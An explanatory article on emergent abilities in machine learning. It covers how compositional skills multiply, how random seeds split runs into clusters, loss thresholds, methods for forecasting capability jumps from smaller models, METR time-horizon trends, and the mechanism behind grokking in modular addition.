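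Some tasks are all-or-nothing however they are scored. If a task needs k skills, and a model has an independent chance p of applying each one correctly, it succeeds with probability p^k. This is the same formula as for exact match, but here the sharp curve describes success at the task itself. A more lenient metric would measure progress on the parts, but the model would still fail the task. *Emergent abilities and grokking* therefore argues that not all sudden abilities are mirages, since one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the rest. Such a jump is real for the user, even if none of the underlying skills improved suddenly.

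Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. The researchers trained the models on some combinations of these properties and then asked for new ones, such as a small blue triangle, which differed in two properties from even the closest training examples. Separate classifiers estimated the probabilities that each generated image had the right shape, colour and size. When the researchers multiplied the three probabilities, performance stayed low and then rose suddenly late in training. When they added them instead, performance appeared to improve steadily.

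Most of the delay came from colour. The models learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the training data, but kept producing too much red, the more common colour. They didn't make small blue triangles until around the fortieth pass. Once shape and size are nearly always right, the product of the three accuracies is almost the same as the accuracy on colour. Much of the late jump therefore comes from the models learning colour late. Multiplying the accuracies hid the earlier progress on shape and size. The experiment also concerns training time, not scale.

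Okawa and colleagues add a simple model in which a network has a fixed chance q of acquiring each skill at every step and never forgets it. After t steps, the chance that it has all n skills is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n.

With q = 0.05, the chance of having one particular skill is 64 per cent after 20 steps, 87 per cent after 40 and 95 per cent after 60. The chance of having ten particular skills at those points is 1, 25 and 62 per cent. Unlike the derivation from token probabilities, this model assumes that the network acquires each skill all at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model that handles single skills reasonably well should handle pairs equally well after a tenfold increase in scale, and groups of four after another tenfold increase.

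A small gain in accuracy per step can make a large practical difference in a task with many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with a constant accuracy p per step has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. In the paper's experiment, language models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Most made almost no mistakes on the first step, but without writing out intermediate reasoning, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step was not constant, and the models made more errors later when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps.

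The assumption of independence was more accurate in a test of simultaneous instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 instructions for a piece of writing, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. Failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. When given eight instructions, the models followed an average of 41 per cent of them, and followed all eight in 5.7 per cent of cases. Raising 0.41 to the eighth power gives 0.08 per cent, and the gap arises largely because the figures pool unequal models. If one model followed 80 per cent of instructions and another 2 per cent, their average would also be 41 per cent, but the first would follow all eight in 17 per cent of cases. With each added instruction, the chance of following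 any one of them also fell to about 92 per cent of its previous value, a decline that a formula with a fixed p does not include.

During ordinary training, combined skills reliably appear after their components, according to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). The multiplicative account predicts this order, but having the components does not always enable a model to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes skills added to a language model through small sets of learned input vectors, with the model itself left unchanged. Each set made the model perform one operation, such as shifting a row of digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. Most of these skills worked almost perfectly alone, so pairs should also work almost perfectly if their accuracy is p². When the model had to apply two in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent on every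 model tested. When it applied them in two separate calls, accuracy was between 88 and 100 per cent. The researchers had trained each digit skill alongside operations that the model already knew, and the skill usually combined well with those operations.

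## Do any jumps remain when scores are continuous and training is repeated?

When each model size is trained only once, as in the 2022 catalogue, a jump between neighbouring sizes may be due as much to luck as to size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured the effect of luck in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training hundreds of small transformers at each size and changing only the random seed. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

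### Hundreds of runs at each size

Each model learned either to count or to add. In the counting task, a model saw two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write out every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences with a length of up to 30 and was tested on sequences with a length of 60. In the addition task, the models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each sum backwards, so the answer to 34 + 28 was 2 and then 6, and every digit carried a label for its position. The researchers used 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. They made the models larger by adding either layers or attention heads in each layer.

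At many model sizes, exact-match accuracy fell into a low and a high cluster. When Zhao and colleagues plotted one model per size, as is usual, some seeds gave a nearly straight line and others a sudden jump, although all the models had the same data and settings. A larger network draws different starting weights even with the same seed number, so each curve is a series of independent draws. The curve jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one, and it looks smooth when successive draws come from the same cluster and that cluster shifts gradually.

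The average score can rise steadily with size even when each run scores either very low or very high. As a simplified example, suppose that every run scores either 0.05 or 0.95, and that the share of successful runs rises by 20 percentage points with each increase in size.

| Size | Successful runs | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.32 | 0.05 |
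| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.05 and 0.95 equally |
| 4 | 70% | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Between the second size and the fourth, the mean rises smoothly from 0.32 to 0.68, while the typical run jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. No run scores near 0.5. A developer who trained one model of each size would see one clean jump 57 per cent of the time, and it could come at any of four places. In another 41 per cent of cases, the curve would fall at least once because a larger model failed where a smaller one had succeeded.

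The addition results were similar. The most common accuracy rose abruptly with size, but the mean rose more smoothly. The researchers counted every run above 20 per cent accuracy as a success. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually, except between two and three layers. In the counting task, however, success became less likely as width increased over a certain range.

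### Two clusters without a threshold metric

Exact match could have produced the clusters by itself, because it can give two fairly similar networks very different scores. If one run gets 95 per cent of the numbers right and another 99.9 per cent, and their errors are independent, the first will write out 5 per cent of 60-number sequences correctly and the second 94 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs with a continuous error measure. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each test sequence and averaged these losses over the test set. On addition, the runs still tended to form two clusters at the sizes where exact match had shown two. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a visible bulge at high losses.

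The researchers based the score on the worst token because errors are rare and an average over a long sequence would hide them. This is reasonable for a task in which one mistake ruins the answer, but it makes the score unusually sensitive to single mistakes. The result therefore does not show that every continuous metric would separate the runs.

### A minimum capacity

No run generalized to longer additions until the models had at least three layers, when the researchers varied depth, or two heads per layer, when they varied width. At these sizes, some runs did very well while others still failed, with few in between. Failing runs had not gradually improved as the models approached these sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* calls this limit the minimum capacity for the task, and it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. Someone who trained a single model at each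 size would probably overestimate it.

The counting task had an even firmer limit. Models with one layer were nearly perfect on sequences of the trained length, but all of them failed at length 60, however wide they were. At a width of eight heads, adding a second layer raised the share of runs that succeeded from zero to 75 per cent, which is hard to describe as a gradual change in probability. Layers come in whole numbers, so no intermediate depth could be tested, and the second layer roughly doubles the size of a network this small. The gradual account describes the results better above the minimum capacity than at it.

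Zhao and colleagues suggest that some runs fail even when the network is large enough to succeed because skills compete for limited capacity, and the starting weights and the order of the data influence which ones the network learns. A later study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere, with models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, is consistent with this. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, some small models could not reliably learn rare tasks even in extremely long training runs, and making a task more frequent in the data may be more efficient than using a larger model. If so, the minimum model size for a skill depends on how often the skill comes up in training.

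### Do runs of language models split in the same way?

The revised paper adds a test of English grammar. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules equally well. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the simpler one moves the first auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the simpler rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data also contained statements to copy, and the researchers varied how many of those statements had nested clauses, which favour the correct rule.

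When 90 per cent of the statements were nested, models with three layers formed a single cluster at around 70 per cent accuracy. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. The runs that scored zero had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently, whereas the three-layer models applied neither rule reliably. The split among the six-layer runs was statistically significant and also appeared in the loss.

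Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models and the MMLU exam. They took the model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with the share of exam questions ranging from 5 per cent to over 20 per cent across mixtures. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they had the resources for only 20 runs per mixture.

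The runs' accuracy scores split into clusters near the share of exam questions at which performance began to rise sharply, and at a share of 10 per cent their losses on MMLU also clustered. At 5 per cent, the weak runs formed a single cluster in accuracy but separate clusters in loss. The continuous metric thus showed differences that the threshold metric hid, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about scoring.

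These 80 runs shared most of their starting weights, and so most of their knowledge, which means they are not independent language models. Much of what the replaced layers had to relearn was how to answer in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute MMLU's sudden rise to learning that format. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) gives an extreme example of how this format can hide differences between models. Across 435 small models, MMLU accuracy took no more than ten different values, all close to 24 per cent, although the models' probabilities differed on all 2,000 questions. The models' preferences among the four answer letters were so fixed that the top choice almost never changed. A low score on such an exam may therefore be a poor measure of knowledge. Hu and Frank make the same point more generally in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*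 (2024), drawing on psychologists' debates about whether children fail a test because they lack an ability or because the test requires too many other skills.

Better evidence comes from models that researchers trained from scratch. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined Pythia, a set of openly released language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. The models had to continue a list of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never learned the task. The successful runs learned it at different times, each as the relevant attention patterns formed, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The share of successes at the end of training therefore depends partly on when training stops. The main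 result uses one prompt per task, but the researchers found that it also holds with several.

Average loss shows little of this variation. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the training losses of the 80 runs had a smooth distribution with a single peak. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) trained a model with 50 million parameters from five seeds and found that the standard deviation of its loss across seeds was only 0.01 on a large collection of web text, but 0.17 on a set of yes-or-no questions. A developer who repeats a run with a new seed and gets the same average loss could wrongly conclude that the seed hardly matters.

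### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Models of the same size can differ so much that size may be the wrong variable to plot scores against. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* uses pretraining loss instead, which is the loss on the general text a model first learns from. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens each and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On every benchmark, the three models' scores followed nearly the same curve when plotted against loss, but mostly did not when plotted against computing operations.

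On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, the similar Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

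The threshold remained under both the Brier score and another continuous metric, the probability of the correct answer. On both exams, that probability began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The study did not rescore the word problems with continuous metrics, so the objection about exact match still applies to them.

The same study also disputes the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA. It suggests that they may have divided the score by the number of answer options. If so, a model that spread its probability evenly would score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA beat those scores. Most of the smooth improvement would then be from worse than uniform guessing to about the same level.

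What survives is a bend in the curve, though, not a leap. Once the loss is below 2.2, scores climb gradually. The study describes a score above chance as zero while the loss L is above a threshold η, and as a rising function of falling loss after that. It combines this with a scaling law that has a floor,

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove and N₀ is a constant. The critical number of parameters is then N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). If α is 0.1, raising η so that it is 10 per cent further above the floor reduces the critical size to 39 per cent of its former value. A modest difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in size, which may be one reason why the published size thresholds varied so much.

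Later work largely supports the idea that loss predicts performance better than size does. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve. But on benchmarks where its models scored near chance, including GSM8K, it measured loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, so it did not test for a threshold there. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) looked for thresholds in small transformers that had to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes acquired one ability at a loss of about 0.065 and another at slightly over 0.1, though the smallest model was an exception on one measure. Because the two abilities had separate thresholds, the shared value of 2.2 is less likely to reflect a general rule.

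That value also depends on the training text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data largely determines how training loss relates to loss on other tasks, while model size and even a very different architecture usually have little effect. Architecture can still matter in very deep networks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a network of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrower layers after both had trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The 64-layer network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the benchmarks.

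*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) most directly challenges the idea of a fixed threshold. They argue that newer models often do better on benchmarks because their training included similar tasks, even if it did not include the test questions. To compare models fairly, they gave old and new ones the same extra training on such tasks. Accuracy on MMLU then began to rise at a much smaller scale, and most of the emergent behaviour disappeared, including cases that the choice of metric could not explain. This suggests that many of the smaller models had lacked practice with the task more than the ability it was meant to measure.

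Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions probably does not fully explain the threshold at 2.2. RACE, a reading test with a similar format, was among the eight benchmarks that improved from the start. It supplies the article that contains the answer, whereas MMLU requires the model to know the subject already. A model may therefore need both practice with the task and enough knowledge before its MMLU score can rise.

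### Sudden for one run, gradual for many

The experiments with many seeds partly support both sides of the debate. Believers in emergence are right that two networks can differ sharply in ability, and that the difference need not vanish under a continuous score. But above the minimum capacity, a larger size mainly changes the odds of acquiring the ability, so a curve with one run per size cannot show the scale at which the ability becomes available. Critics are right that there is often a gradual change behind the jump, but in these experiments it is a change in the probability of acquiring the ability across many runs, not hidden partial success in each run. Averaging over runs can hide sudden differences between them, just as averaging over animals can hide sudden learning in each animal.

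This matters most for large models, which developers can rarely afford to train twice. If a model of a given size has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring an ability, three runs would all fail 34 per cent of the time, so three failures are weak evidence that models of that size cannot learn it. Ten runs would all fail only 3 per cent of the time.

Clusters across seeds may also help researchers decide where to look inside a network. Barez and colleagues describe three signs that an ability depends on a distinct, specialized mechanism: clusters across seeds, sudden changes during training, and a rise across model sizes. An ability that shows all three is a strong candidate for having such a mechanism, but researchers can confirm this only by examining the network's parts.

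## Can a jump be forecast from smaller models?

How steeply performance rises does not by itself determine how easy the rise is to forecast. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI forecast how well the model would solve short programming problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecasts were accurate for most of the problems but too high for the easiest ones, which smaller models already solved best.

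Forecasting is much easier once scores have begun to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, distinguish tasks on which current models already beat chance from tasks on which all of them still score at chance. Forecasters can extend the existing trend in the first case, but in the second they need some other measurement that changes while the score stays flat.

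### Forecasting a smoother quantity

OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the curve closely matched GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. To study programming ability, the researchers used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and tested them on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short Python function. They estimated each problem's pass rate, the share of attempts that produce a working program, and averaged the negative logarithms of these rates. This average fell roughly as a power law as computation increased.

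Taking the logarithm of the pass rate turns an accelerating curve into one that is easy to extend. If each tenfold increase in computation halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate on one problem, three such increases take the pass rate from 1 per cent to 10, 32 and then 56 per cent, even though the negative logarithm shrinks by the same factor each time.

OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended, so it could not have chosen the formula to suit the result. But it left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every small model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. The test therefore included no ability that the small models lacked altogether. OpenAI also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rates, which does not determine the share of problems solved. Two problems with pass rates of 1 and 100 per cent have the same average logarithm as two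 with pass rates of 10 per cent, but a model would solve about half of the first pair and a tenth of the second.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the accuracy of its Llama 3 models in two steps. Meta used models trained with up to 10²² operations to forecast the loss on correct answers, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. It also used older Llama 2 models, trained with more computation, to fit the curve, so the second step did not rely on small models alone. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) also uses two steps. Training its small models took 0.45 per cent of the computation used for the 32-billion-parameter target model. The forecasts came within 3 percentage points of the actual scores on three tests of everyday reasoning, but the errors were larger on school science questions.

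### Measuring very low success rates

A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost always score zero on an ordinary test. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models retry each problem until they had solved it once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. The method, called PassUntil, does not suit multiple-choice questions, because lucky guesses would hide such small differences.

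The researchers trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a curve for each problem and forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval they forecast 5.987 per cent, and the model scored 5.990. That precision was partly luck, since for a second series of models, trained on different data, they forecast 4.40 per cent and the model scored 4.28. When the task was naming a film from emojis, they forecast 0.31 per cent and the actual score was 0.26. The largest model was trained with only about two and a half times as much computation as the next largest, and its scores were still low. The experiment shows that the flat stretch has a measurable slope, but not that the slope can be extended far enough to predict a large jump.

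On some tasks the slope changes. If the scaling law for loss carries over to a task, then log(−log p), where p is the success rate, falls in a straight line as the log of model size N increases. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require a model to learn an unusual rule from examples in the prompt. On five of them the line bent downwards, so success grew faster than the law predicts. On the other three, some small models never succeeded within the limit on attempts. Each test had only 20 questions, and the researchers fitted these curves afterwards and made no forecasts.

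Hu and colleagues prove that a task with several steps would not produce this bend if each step followed the scaling law, because the hardest step would increasingly hold back progress. They suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits, sets of parts that each carry out a computation, and that a better one takes over as networks grow, though they call their check of this hypothesis superficial. For example, suppose one circuit succeeds with probability exp(−5N^(−0.1)) and another with probability exp(−10/N), where N is in billions of parameters, and the network always uses the better one. At 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, the first circuit is better, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. Extending that trend gives 1.9 per cent at 10 billion, but by then the second circuit succeeds 37 per cent of the time. More precise scoring of the small models would not have revealed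 the coming jump, but examining their internals might have, as it has in some cases of grokking.

### Making the task easier

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, lets weaker models start to succeed at it, and more examples lower the threshold further. Snell and colleagues used this to forecast the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning. They took checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. They then fitted the formula

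E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast.

On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the actual threshold. The researchers then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. Measured in computation, the lead was 4.3-fold for MMLU, 3.9-fold for the word problems in GSM8K, 2.3-fold for a test of grammar and 1.9-fold for one of common sense. OpenAI made a forecast with a 1,000-fold lead, but the ability was already rising. The GSM8K figure excludes a forecast from somewhat stronger checkpoints that failed, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise.

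For Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the team forecast that success on a hard programming test would begin at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 in the loss means misjudging the necessary size by a factor of more than two. Meta released no LLaMA 2 model large enough to test the forecast.

A newer method gives models hints instead of practice. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. They described accuracy as an S-shaped function, with a floor, of

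β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help and the βs are constants. More help therefore has the same effect as more scale. A small model that fails alone but succeeds with a moderate hint provides information about how much larger it would have to be to succeed unaided. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The researchers tested this method on Delphi, a family of open models built for studying scaling. Without hints, the models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved at most about 2 per cent of GSM8K problems. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the hint-based method forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. A standard curve fitted to the scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. The standard curve did far worse on a high-school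 mathematics competition. Fitted to the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models, it forecast nearly 100 per cent for a larger one that scored 12 per cent. The hint-based forecast was off by 3 points.

This is a thousandfold lead on an ability that the small models barely had, and a much longer lead than fine-tuning gave. But OpenAI committed to its forecast in advance, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the scores of models that already existed. They also needed worked solutions and several seeds for most model sizes. With the single seed per size originally available for most of the family, their average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Loss remains easier to forecast than accuracy. For the same family, *Meta Models* (2026) reports forecasting the largest model's loss with an error of only 0.032, using models with at most 1/333 of its compute.

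### The trouble with wrong options

GSM8K requires a written answer. On a multiple-choice test, accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. In this invented example, three models choose between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne as the capital of Australia. The probabilities do not add up to one because each model also gives some probability to other words.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Loss on "Canberra" | Canberra's share of the three | Brier score (lower is better) | Grade |
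|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 45% | 0.45 | Right |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 40% | 0.65 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.19 | Right |

From the small model to the medium one, the probability of the right answer triples and the loss falls by almost half. But the medium model has also learned to associate Australia with Sydney, so it now gets the question wrong. If this happened on 20 questions of a 100-question test, and 5 others went from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 15 points even if the loss improved on every question.

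In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training computation. On a set of hard science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. It was above 0.75 for only 40 per cent once they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options. Grading the answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

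Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation. The 2023 paper on mirages, by the same lead author, had used that score to make jumps disappear, but a smoother curve is not necessarily easier to forecast. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because one strong wrong option can beat the right one even if the wrong options are weak on average. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with scale, so forecasters might be able to fit a curve to each wrong option. But at any given probability of the right answer, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

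### How often do the curves hold?

Published successes may make forecasting look more reliable than it is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple curve when plotted against the loss on only 18 of them. On the other 28, it jumped, fell, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend.

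The other 61 per cent may still be predictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues count a smooth S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extend from its flat part. Some results also changed with the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance went up and down in one collection of models but followed a clean curve in another, whose developers had used more answer options and a different setup. On a set of yes-no questions, one collection showed no trend because its models all had similar losses. An average can also stay flat when performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions.

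*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network, trained on the records of openly available models to predict how accuracy will develop. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, so while accuracy is flat, its forecast depends on the losses alone.

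### Steady totals and single abilities

Measures that combine many tasks have often been steadier than scores on single tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, records how long people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. For time horizons, that means doubling at regular intervals.

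The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time would stay the same if all the horizons changed by the same factor.

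A forecast based on a smooth trend can still be wrong if the trend's pace changes. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That month, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

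These trends also track progress by release date, so they do not separate the effect of scale from those of better data and training methods. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results in training. It cautions that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have accelerated as much.

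A total score can rise steadily even if every ability it measures appears suddenly. Suppose a test has 120 tasks and the best model suddenly masters five more each month. The score rises in a straight line for two years, and after six months anyone could extend the line. But if the order is random, no one could use the line to predict which five tasks will be next, and each of the 90 remaining tasks has only about a 6 per cent chance of being mastered in the next month. The steady rise does rule out a large share of the tasks changing in the same month, because the total would then jump too.

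The trend also reveals little about abilities outside the test. According to Newsroom America, METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the models' new AI evaluations useful.

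## What happens inside a network that generalizes long after it has memorized?

A forecaster who has only test scores can predict little while they stay flat. Grokking is an extreme case, because for most of the run neither training nor test accuracy gives any sign that the network will later generalize. But grokking also happens in networks small enough for researchers to analyze, and they have worked out in detail what changes inside one of them before its test accuracy rises.

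### Filling in a table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of a table. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers start again from 0 after 96. There, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input contained no hint that 5 comes after 4.

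The researchers trained the network on half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. That rise looks sudden on a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, where it fills the last sixth of the plot, but it takes up nine tenths of the training steps.

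The choice of metric does not explain the delay. The loss on the test entries, which is a continuous metric, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 while accuracy stayed flat. Anyone looking for hidden progress in the loss would have concluded that the network was moving away from the solution.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, the network had to combine two rearrangements of five objects. When it trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data added 40 to 50 per cent to the median time to generalization. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. Memorization still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized, even when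 it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization, compared with most of the other techniques that Power and colleagues tried. This common technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights that do not help to reduce the loss fade away. The researchers used it in most of their experiments but left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalization can come. That delay is therefore an extreme case, but it also shows that grokking can happen without weight decay.

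### Addition on a clock

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay in a circle-like pattern. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It memorized these sums quickly but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

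The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. So 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give its position on the circle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, a is at the angle wa and b at wb. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them multiply these values together to get the position of the sum:

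cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the clock example, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for the number 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for the number 5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, which is the position of 2 o'clock. The output layer then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

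The score is highest when c is the right answer. On the clock, 2 scores 1, its neighbour 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3° apart, so an answer that is off by one scores cos(2π/113), about 0.998 of the maximum. A network's output probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so to make the right answer 100 times as probable as its neighbour, the network would have to multiply these scores by about 3,000. That would require large weights.

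Using several circles solves this problem. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the basic angle, so w becomes 2πk/113. At frequency 14, eight steps make almost one full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 gets a score of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same answer gets −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. Nanda and colleagues found frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the network they studied most closely. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6. Doubling the scores would then make the right answer more than 100 times as probable as any other.

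### Evidence for the method

The researchers first noticed regular waves in the network's weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the weights that represent the input numbers, and the later parts of the network used only five. A single wave in a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' outputs along the directions that the method predicts. A sum of five waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the final scores.

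Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation to test whether the network relies on these waves, since a good fit does not prove that it does. Deleting any of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything else lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest was slightly harmful. Removing the key frequencies from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

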